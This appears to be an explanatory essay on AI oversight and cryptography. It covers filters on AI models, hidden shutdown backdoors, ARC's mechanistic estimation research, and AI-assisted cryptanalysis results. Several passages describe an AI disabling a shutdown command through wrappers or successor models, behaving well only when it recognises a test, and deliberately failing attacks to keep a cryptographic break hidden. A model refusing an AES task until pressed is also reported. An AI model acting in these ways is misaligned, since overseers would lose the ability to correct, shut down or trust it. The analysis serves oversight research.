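Many developers use a separate model, cheaper to run than their main one, to block harmful requests or answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot be secure in general, assuming the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to solve.

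"In general" means that some models defeat every such filter. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary language model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways. The theorem also assumes that the filter lets ordinary harmless requests through, so the filter can't block everything it can't verify.

The verifier in an interactive proof can be much weaker than the prover because it may reject any claim that comes without a proof. A filter gets no proof that a request is harmless, so it has to work that out by itself.

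An overseer who wants a general guarantee therefore has two options, and the first is to give the filter about as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself is safe, and that a trusted system of equal ability could replace the untrusted one. They direct this argument at Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals and could monitor other systems. But a system that only evaluates actions may be easier to make safe than one that takes them, so an equally powerful monitor could still be worth building.

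Giving the filter as much computing power as the model may not be enough either. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters on a model's *answers*, and it applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. In their setting, an answer is harmful because of its consequences in the world, which the filter can't look up.

The other option is to look inside the model. The theorems cover only filters that use a model's inputs and outputs, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve its architecture and weights. The theorems don't apply to a monitor that reads the model's internal state while it runs. It can reuse computation the model has already done, which may partly make up for being less powerful. It still has to interpret what it reads, and the results on undetectable backdoors suggest that this won't always be possible.

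In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove under several cryptographic assumptions that a defence that does extra computation after receiving the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance. A monitor that does more computation on a suspicious request may therefore provide a defence that no amount of earlier training could.

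### A hidden shutdown command

An overseer could also use a backdoor for protection. Aaronson imagines a model trained to switch itself off when it receives a secret instruction. If cryptography hid this behaviour in the weights, even the model couldn't find the instruction by examining its own weights in any realistic amount of time.

But the model could disable the command without finding it. Aaronson describes a model that wraps itself in a program that checks its output for any sign that the model is about to obey a shutdown command, and replaces that output. The model could also train a successor with the same goals but without the command. The methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them pose the same difficulty, because they work just as well on a backdoor that the overseer wants to keep.

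Aaronson therefore asks how to define an *unremovable* backdoor. Since a model could always remove a backdoor by retraining from scratch, he suggests a weaker requirement, that removal would take away more of the model's capabilities than it is willing to lose. The definition would have to cover wrappers and successor models as well as changes to the weights. It would also have to specify what the model values, because a model that cared more about avoiding shutdown than about its capabilities might accept the loss.

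## Explanations that fall short of proof

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on every input, and tests on random inputs will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, is looking for explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can check but that, unlike proofs, may turn out to be wrong.

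### Heuristic arguments

A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity by reasoning about how a system works, filling gaps in the reasoning with assumptions, such as that two events are independent. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector goes off for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by sampling the detector's output would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

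A proof would have to rule out every hidden connection between the conditions, whereas the heuristic argument assumes there is none until someone points one out. If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, far above the estimate.

Sampling relies on a different assumption, that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A heuristic argument treats the scores as independent coin tosses, so the 1,000 known scores provide no information about the others, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, almost zero. The Riemann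 hypothesis implies that over long ranges the scores cancel out almost as well as coin tosses would.

ARC calls estimates of the second kind *mechanistic*, though it has no formal definition of the word. A model may behave well on every sample because it recognises a test, and an overseer who generalises from those samples could then be wrong about it. Mechanistic estimates appeal to overseers because they never generalise from samples of the model's behaviour, so they can't go wrong in this way.

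### Why a coincidence should have a reason

ARC's programme rests on the belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which no gate ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has the property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V*, which receives a circuit *C* and an advice string *π*, such that:

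- For every *C* with property *P*, there is a *π* of length polynomial in the size of *C* that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such *π* exists.

There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them produces an output ending in *n* zeros with probability 2^(−*n*). The probability that none does is

(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*)

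For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a violation, so the expected number of violations is 1,024. The probability of having none is about e^(−1024), or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

An unlikely event needs no special explanation if it has enough opportunities to happen. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck. Neyman suggests random circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate has 40,320 possible forms. For *n* = 10 that allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ designs, so many of them could have the property by accident. But as *n* increases, the probability that a random circuit has the property shrinks much faster than the number of designs grows. At *n* = 20 the probability is below one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ designs, so any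 circuit of that size with the property almost certainly has some structure that explains it. One such circuit flips every bit, which turns *n* final zeros into *n* final ones.

An explanation that satisfies *V* can still be wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. Only 2^*n* cases matter, each with a 2^(−*n*) chance of a violation, so the property holds by chance about 37% of the time. *V* must accept the circuits where it holds, but the only structure *π* can describe is that the first *n* bits stay the same. The same *π* would make *V* accept the other 63%, which lack the property. This is consistent with the conjecture because such circuits are extremely rare among random ones.

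If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. The connection is that any logic formula can be turned into a circuit that leaves its last *n* bits alone if the first *n* satisfy the formula, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has the property exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Neyman expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He still thinks people could find a working verifier.

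### The same question for neural networks

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks that take 2*n* bits and output *n* real numbers. An output with no positive numbers represents a catastrophe. The task is to distinguish a network with random weights from a safe one, which gives at least one positive number for every input. If each output number is negative half the time, independently of the others, a random network avoids catastrophe on all 2^(2*n*) inputs with probability about e^(−2^*n*), as before. A single catastrophic input proves that a network is unsafe. Christiano conjectures that safe networks also have short witnesses, which would establish with about 99% confidence that a network is not just a random one.

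The question makes sense only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, show that this depends on the *activation function* *σ*, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. For suitably scaled random weights, the correlation between the network's values on two different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when *σ* is nonlinear and

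E[*σ*(*z*)] = 0, where *z* follows the standard normal distribution.

The function tanh meets this condition. The common choice ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*) doesn't, because its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If two inputs produce values with a correlation of 0.5 in one layer of a very wide ReLU network, the correlation rises to 0.61 in the next layer and 0.68 in the one after. A deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input, so it would not be surprising if none of its outputs were catastrophic. Subtracting the mean solves the problem. With *σ*(*z*) = ReLU(*z*) − 1/√(2π), the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then 0.36.

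The theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. Even then, the remaining dependence between outputs is much larger than in random reversible circuits. The conjecture as Dunbar and Aaronson state it has only *n* input bits for *n* outputs. A random network would have the property by chance about 37% of the time, so *V* would have to accept far more than 1% of random networks. Aaronson's version with 2*n* input bits avoids this problem.

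### Grounds for belief and doubt

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) bases his confidence on the history of science. People have simulated billiard balls, counted primes and run search algorithms on random logic formulas, and the results often surprised them at first. In essentially every case, he argues, someone eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the result. He sees neural networks as more complex than these systems but not different in kind. There is also some evidence from ARC's experiments, in which, according to Neyman, small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure.

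Aaronson is sceptical and thinks a network that never gives catastrophic outputs may, by default, avoid them for a reason nobody could understand. Christiano's examples don't settle the question, since they come from systems simple enough for people to study, and small circuits have little room for complicated reasons.

Scrambling a circuit to hide how it works would not by itself refute the conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exist, even if no one can find it. Someone could cryptographically scramble a circuit that has an obvious explanation, so that no efficient method recovers the original. But *π* could then contain the original circuit, its explanation and the random choices used in the scrambling, and *V* could repeat the scrambling to confirm the match.

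For the same reason, a proof of the conjecture would help an overseer less than it might seem. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a working verifier as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network's weights, but someone who has only the weights would still have to find *π*. Aaronson also mentions that a polynomial-time program might be able to tell safe networks from random ones without any advice, a stronger result that would help an overseer directly.

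If the conjecture is false, Dunbar and Aaronson would expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models. This doesn't strictly follow, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, and a few strange ones that training would never produce could be enough to refute it. Neyman says that a refutation might still lead ARC to lose faith in its approach and change direction, unless the conjecture failed for a reason unrelated to explanations.

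### Estimating behaviour without running the network

ARC's more practical goal is the *matching sampling principle*. It states that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method that, given a suitable explanation of the network, estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's description. Because an explanation could simply state the average, the principle also requires the method to accurately answer randomly chosen questions about the network, whose answers the explanation can't list in advance.

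The best result so far concerns networks with random weights, which need no explanation because training has put no structure into them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from normally distributed inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution. If a unit's weighted sum follows the standard normal distribution, for instance, the average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), which can be calculated without running the network. In later layers the values are only approximately normal, so the method tracks *cumulants*, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from the normal distribution. Tracking more orders takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

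For networks of width *n* and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches a mean squared error of about *ε*² in time proportional to *n*/*ε*², compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires *ε*² to be at most about 1/*n*². The error is averaged over random choices of weights, so it may be larger for a particular network.

They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, measuring computation in arithmetic operations. To reach the same accuracy, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation as their best methods with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight layers, their methods did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Their methods also compare less favourably in actual running time, because the current code spends most of its time on minor steps.

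The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. One test estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeded 3, with sampling limited to 5,695 runs. When the event is rarer than one in 5,695, sampling does worse than a guess of zero. The new method's typical error was under 30% even for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000. A developer could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and the model might learn to avoid it even if it never occurred in training.

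*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar methods for other random problems, such as counting the satisfying assignments of random 3-SAT formulas and computing the permanents of random matrices.

### From random networks to trained ones

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks, the inductive step, to be much harder. Wu and colleagues made a small start by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using only mechanistic estimates of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

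Even random networks remain difficult when they are deep. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that success on AlgZoo, a collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe learned structure and use it in an estimate.

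Deduction also can't reveal which inputs a model will receive in the real world, such as how often people will ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to deceive its overseers, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. Winer makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned. An overseer also needs a formal definition of a catastrophe. One proposal is to have other AI models investigate each output, but a more capable model might fool them.

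*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, objects that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out. A model's hidden plan may have no effect on its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance might omit it. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full understanding of neural networks by other methods, but has moved towards work with more immediate safety uses (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

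### Whether a digest of training is enough

Cryptographic scrambling could make it infeasible to find an explanation from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms in the network. ARC hopes this will take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time.

In principle, a complete explanation can be very short. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight of AlphaZero. But using this description would require repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that produce the same network, each longer than the last but faster to run.

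Aaronson describes a more general question posed by Neyman. Let *x* be the training data and all random choices made in training, *n*² bits in total, and let *f*(*x*) be the trained model, *n* bits long. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from *x* but not from *f*(*x*). Is there always an easily computed digest of *x*, of length proportional to *n*, that makes the same facts easy to compute?

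Aaronson's candidate for a counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let *N* be the product of two large primes *p* and *q* that nobody knows, and let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when *b*^*x* is divided by *N*, for a fixed number *b*. The facts to compute are the remainders when *c*^*x* is divided by *N*, for other numbers *c*. They are easy to compute from *x*, but there is no known efficient way to compute them from *f*(*x*).

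A short digest does exist. It is the remainder of *x* after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is enough to determine the remainder of *c*^*x* after division by *N* for any *c* that shares no factor with *N*. Take *N* = 7 × 13 = 91, *b* = 2 and *x* = 1,000. The "model" is the remainder of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ after division by 91, which is 16. Since (7 − 1)(13 − 1) = 72, the digest is the remainder of 1,000 after division by 72, which is 64. Both 3¹⁰⁰⁰ and 3⁶⁴ leave remainder 81 when divided by 91, so the digest gives the right answer for *c* = 3.

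But computing this digest requires knowing (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which reveals the primes. In the example, 91 − 72 + 1 = 20 is the sum of 7 and 13, and two numbers are easy to find from their sum and product. Aaronson sees no way to compute this or any other digest of similar length without factoring *N*. He notes that the example would fail against a quantum computer, which could factor *N* efficiently.

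The function is also nothing like the training of a neural network, so a practical digest might exist for real models even if the example is correct. If no such digest exists, an overseer would have to keep the full training record or decide before training ends which facts about the model to compute.

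## The hardness assumptions and how they are holding up

Aaronson's candidate for a model that has no short digest works only if nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. Many other results also rest on hardness assumptions, but some do not.

| Guarantee or limit | Hardness assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs for PSPACE, layer-by-layer checks of shallow circuits, debate, checks that rewind the prover | None | – |
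| Limits on checking computations that consult an oracle, undecidability of program behaviour | None | – |
| Succinct arguments from hash trees | Collision-resistant hash functions | A prover can get false claims accepted |
| Signed oracle answers | One-way functions, for the signatures | A prover can forge answers |
| Proofs in which the prover computes on encrypted questions | Usually lattice problems | A prover can read the questions and prepare false answers |
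| No fast method certifies all safe neural networks and no unsafe ones | P ≠ NP | Such a method exists |
| Undetectable backdoors in certain models | Lattice problems or planted clique | An overseer may be able to detect them |
| No efficient backdoor defence for general circuits | One-way functions and program obfuscation | Such a defence may exist |
| Filters much weaker than their model are insecure in general | Time-lock puzzles, which parallel computing cannot speed up | A cheap filter may be enough |
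| The argument from 100 intervals, Aaronson's missing digest | Factoring | These examples fail, but others may not |

The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually linked points that someone has hidden in a large random network. A time-lock puzzle requires many steps that must be done in sequence, so a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. The standard puzzle starts with 2 and squares it *t* times modulo *N*, the product of two secret primes. For *N* = 91 and *t* = 10, the result is 2¹⁰²⁴ modulo 91, which is 16. Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 13 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 16 with the shortcut from Aaronson's example, so they need four squarings instead of ten. For a 2,048-bit *N* and a trillion squarings, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. This puzzle therefore fails if factoring is easy, though other designs might survive.

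### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard. No existing proof rules out any of them. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) uses these worlds to examine how AI might affect cryptography.

- **Algorithmica:** P equals NP, so anyone who can efficiently check a solution can also efficiently find one.
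- **Heuristica:** NP problems have hard instances, but they are so rare that nobody can generate them efficiently.
- **Pessiland:** Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions. One-way functions don't exist.
- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist, and with them digital signatures and encryption between people who already share a key. Two strangers can't agree on a secret over a public channel.
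- **Cryptomania:** Public-key encryption exists, so strangers can do this too.

Most theorists believe the real world is either Minicrypt or Cryptomania. One-way functions are plausible because there are many ways to scramble an input, and it would be surprising if all were easy to undo. Public-key encryption needs much more structure, and only a few mathematical problems are known to provide it.

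The protocols with statistical soundness work in all five worlds. Signatures need at least Minicrypt. Hash trees probably do too, although nobody has shown how to build collision-resistant functions from one-way functions alone. Proofs in which the prover computes on encrypted questions need Cryptomania. Pessiland would be the worst world for an overseer, because a prover could forge succinct arguments while the searches an overseer wants to run would still be hard.

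Hiding bad behaviour may not require Cryptomania. A supplier could build a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a valid digital signature. An overseer without the secret key could never find such an input by testing. However, an overseer who read the model's code might notice the signature check in this simple version.

### Hardness helps both sides

If someone found a practical algorithm for 3-SAT, an overseer could find anything that a fast program can check. It could find an input that makes a neural network give a forbidden output, or learn that none exists. It could find any formal proof below a given length. It could also work out who should win a debate with a fixed number of turns, if a program could judge it.

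A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not help the overseer find the one clause in a long contract that a lawyer would object to, because the algorithm needs an explicit formula and the lawyer is an oracle, which the overseer can only query. Such an algorithm would also break one-way functions, and with them succinct arguments, signatures and nearly all encryption.

All this assumes that the overseer has the algorithm. If only the overseen system had it, the system could forge succinct arguments, and the overseer still could not find the system's backdoors. Breaking an assumption therefore helps the overseer only if the overseer learns of the break. Intelligence agencies have usually kept such discoveries secret, according to AI Frontiers, and an AI system might have similar reasons to do so.

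### The overseen system as codebreaker

Cryptographers trust an assumption mainly because capable people have tried to break it for years and failed. The number of people trying is often small. According to AI Frontiers, the main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps a few hundred in any branch of post-quantum cryptography, the search for schemes that would withstand quantum computers.

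A scheme that has survived years of scrutiny can still prove weaker than expected. SIKE had passed early rounds of review by NIST when researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computation on an ordinary PC. McEliece had withstood attacks for almost 50 years before August 2026, when researchers who acknowledged help from AI published a new one. Preliminary estimates put the computation this attack needs to find a key below NIST's security thresholds.

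Ordinary cryptography defends against outsiders who know roughly as much mathematics as the defenders, but in oversight the overseen system itself must be unable to break the hardness assumption. If that system is a better mathematician than any human, decades of failed human attempts to break the assumption are weak evidence about what it can do. Cryptanalysis also suits reinforcement learning, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, which gives a clear reward, and researchers can weaken a cipher until it is just hard enough for a model to learn from.

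Failed attacks by equally capable models would be better evidence, provided that the models really tried. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, it declined because it considered progress impossible. It made progress only after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. A model could also fail deliberately to keep a break for itself, as in exploration hacking. It therefore makes sense to have several models attack an assumption, including some unconnected to the system under oversight.

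### July to September: signatures, ciphers and RSA numbers

The attempt on AES was part of a project that Anthropic published on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper also reports a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK had come through two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not a lattice expert and mostly helped to manage the project.

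The attack uses a symmetry that maps HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, onto itself. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a second team using GPT-5.6 had attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route.

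The attack on AES covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody could carry it out. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack. Anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack can't be checked this way. Mythos found it in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

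Anthropic also reports small gains, less than tenfold, in attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. Poseidon matters for oversight because its designers made it for succinct proofs. Its simple algebraic form means that proving its computations takes little computing power, but it also gives attackers more structure to exploit.

In September, two people set factoring records. *New RSA number factored* (2026) reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software for graphics processors and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

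Encryption in practice commonly uses numbers with 2,048 bits. The cost of the number field sieve, the fastest known method on ordinary computers, grows roughly as

e^(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about 30 billion times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, or around a trillion GPU-years. Both records came from running a known method more efficiently, so they aren't evidence that factoring is easier than cryptographers thought.

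### October: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for formulas with *n* letters. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes

2^(O(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The same algorithm counts the satisfying assignments, and it works for any fixed number of items per bracket. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

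The new exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of *n* once *n* is large enough, but its ratio to *n* shrinks very slowly. With a hidden constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent equals *n* when *n* is 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing. It is still 66% of *n* at *n* = 2¹⁰⁰, and drops to 13% only at *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The actual algorithm starts to save time even later. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider also confirmed that the machine-checked statement expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound.

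This is an *asymptotic* break, which changes how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem. A *practical* break reduces the computation needed at sizes people use. The attack on HAWK was nearly the opposite of the ETH refutation, because it left the growth exponential but cut the computation needed to break the smallest version by a factor of millions. An overseer deciding whether to accept a proof today should worry mainly about practical breaks. Asymptotic breaks matter because they reveal previously unknown structure that someone may later learn to exploit at smaller sizes.

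None of the guarantees in the table depends on ETH. Theorists had used it mostly to show that other problems are hard, such as finding a group of *k* mutually linked points in a network. Those conclusions are no longer supported, but they may still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity. The algorithm doesn't speed up all NP problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces too many letters. A comparable speed-up for all of NP would need a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.01.

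### November: lower bounds and factoring

Some of the results in November showed that problems are hard. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns the permanent, the quantity that Lund and colleagues first verified with the sum-check protocol. A circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix with a polynomial number of gates. For the permanent, Anthropic proved that it needs at least

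e^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)))

gates, where Ω hides a constant factor, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. This eventually exceeds every polynomial. But for *n* = 1,000 and a hidden constant of 1, it is only about *n*^1.9, so an asymptotic proof of hardness may offer as little protection at realistic sizes as an asymptotic attack does harm.

Whether P equals NP is still open. OpenAI has also proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^(9/4) steps and no fewer. Aaronson (2026) then wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds open. It would confirm that no fast method can certify every safe neural network,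 but it would not show that one-way functions exist, so the soundness of succinct arguments would remain an assumption.

On 25 November Google released six papers by an AI system, two of them about factoring. Rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring method, and some people took these papers to be the source. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes an engineer who pointed out that the papers contain no faster way to break RSA. One of them proves, without unproven assumptions, an upper bound on factoring time that has the same form as the number field sieve's running time. But according to the Chinese news report *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文* (杨, 2026), the constant in the bound is 105 instead of about 1.92. For a 2,048-bit number, that bound is far larger than the number of steps needed to try every possible divisor.

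### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which form the basis of the main post-quantum standards. To save space, these standards use *structured* lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates a whole block of the lattice by a fixed rule. For example, the list (3, 1, 4, 2) gives the next row (−2, 3, 1, 4). Each number moves one place to the right, and the last moves to the front with its sign reversed, so 256 numbers can describe a table with 65,536 entries. The length of the list is the *degree* *n*, and the *rank* *k* measures how many such blocks the lattice combines. An *unstructured* lattice has no such rule, so keys based on it are much longer.

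One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that uses this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, gives its running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

ignoring polynomial factors. For a fixed rank this is *quasi-polynomial*, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. A cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

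The real exponent is much larger. The review group estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer but are still well beyond what anyone can run. The group calls the new attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large to arise in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the standardised schemes use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree at 256, so the finding that security grows more slowly with degree doesn't directly apply to them.

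The review group nevertheless expects improvements soon, though it doesn't know whether they will make any practical system easier to break. Long-term confidence that structured lattices can resist quantum computers has therefore fallen. Confidence in unstructured lattices has risen, because Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundation. Anthropic also found no better attack on either type using ordinary computers. However, the group mentions that others have used OpenAI's refutation of ETH, an assumption about logic formulas that had seemed unrelated to lattices, to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers.

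This both helps and hurts an overseer. Proofs that compute on encrypted questions can use unstructured lattices, though less efficiently, and their security is now better supported. But a backdoor whose secrecy depends on unstructured lattices is also better hidden than before.

### December: a warning without details

On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They added that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that no AI company has announced a break of RSA, but that the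 wording does not rule out discoveries not yet public.

The review group also advises adopting the new standards, even though the recent result weakens confidence in them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

Shortly before these announcements, Aaronson (2026) said in *Every call* that he had heard rumours of more dangerous breaks but had no specific information. He thought it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed. The public record can't settle whether such breaks exist, since a company or government that had one would have good reason not to publish it at once.

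### Designing for assumptions that may fail

Overseers can rely less on hardness assumptions by using protocols with statistical soundness, such as those in the first row of the table, wherever these exist. Complete formal proofs don't need a hardness assumption either. The main cases that neither method covers are long computations whose steps depend on one another.

A careless implementation of the sum-check protocol can reintroduce a hardness assumption. Computers often stretch a short random seed into a long string of pseudorandom numbers, which are unpredictable only if one-way functions exist. A prover that could predict the next number from those already sent could cheat. The overseer should take its random numbers from a physical source instead.

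If a protocol needs a hash function, one with little algebraic structure is probably safer than one like Poseidon, even if proofs take longer to produce. The overseer can also use two unrelated functions and join their fingerprints. Two documents then have the same joint fingerprint only if they collide under both functions, so the commitment holds as long as either function remains collision-resistant. The review group recommends similar hybrids for encryption, built on different mathematical foundations, and urges NIST to standardise more varied designs. Hybrids protect against the failure of one assumption but not against a practical algorithm for all of NP, which would break every scheme at once.

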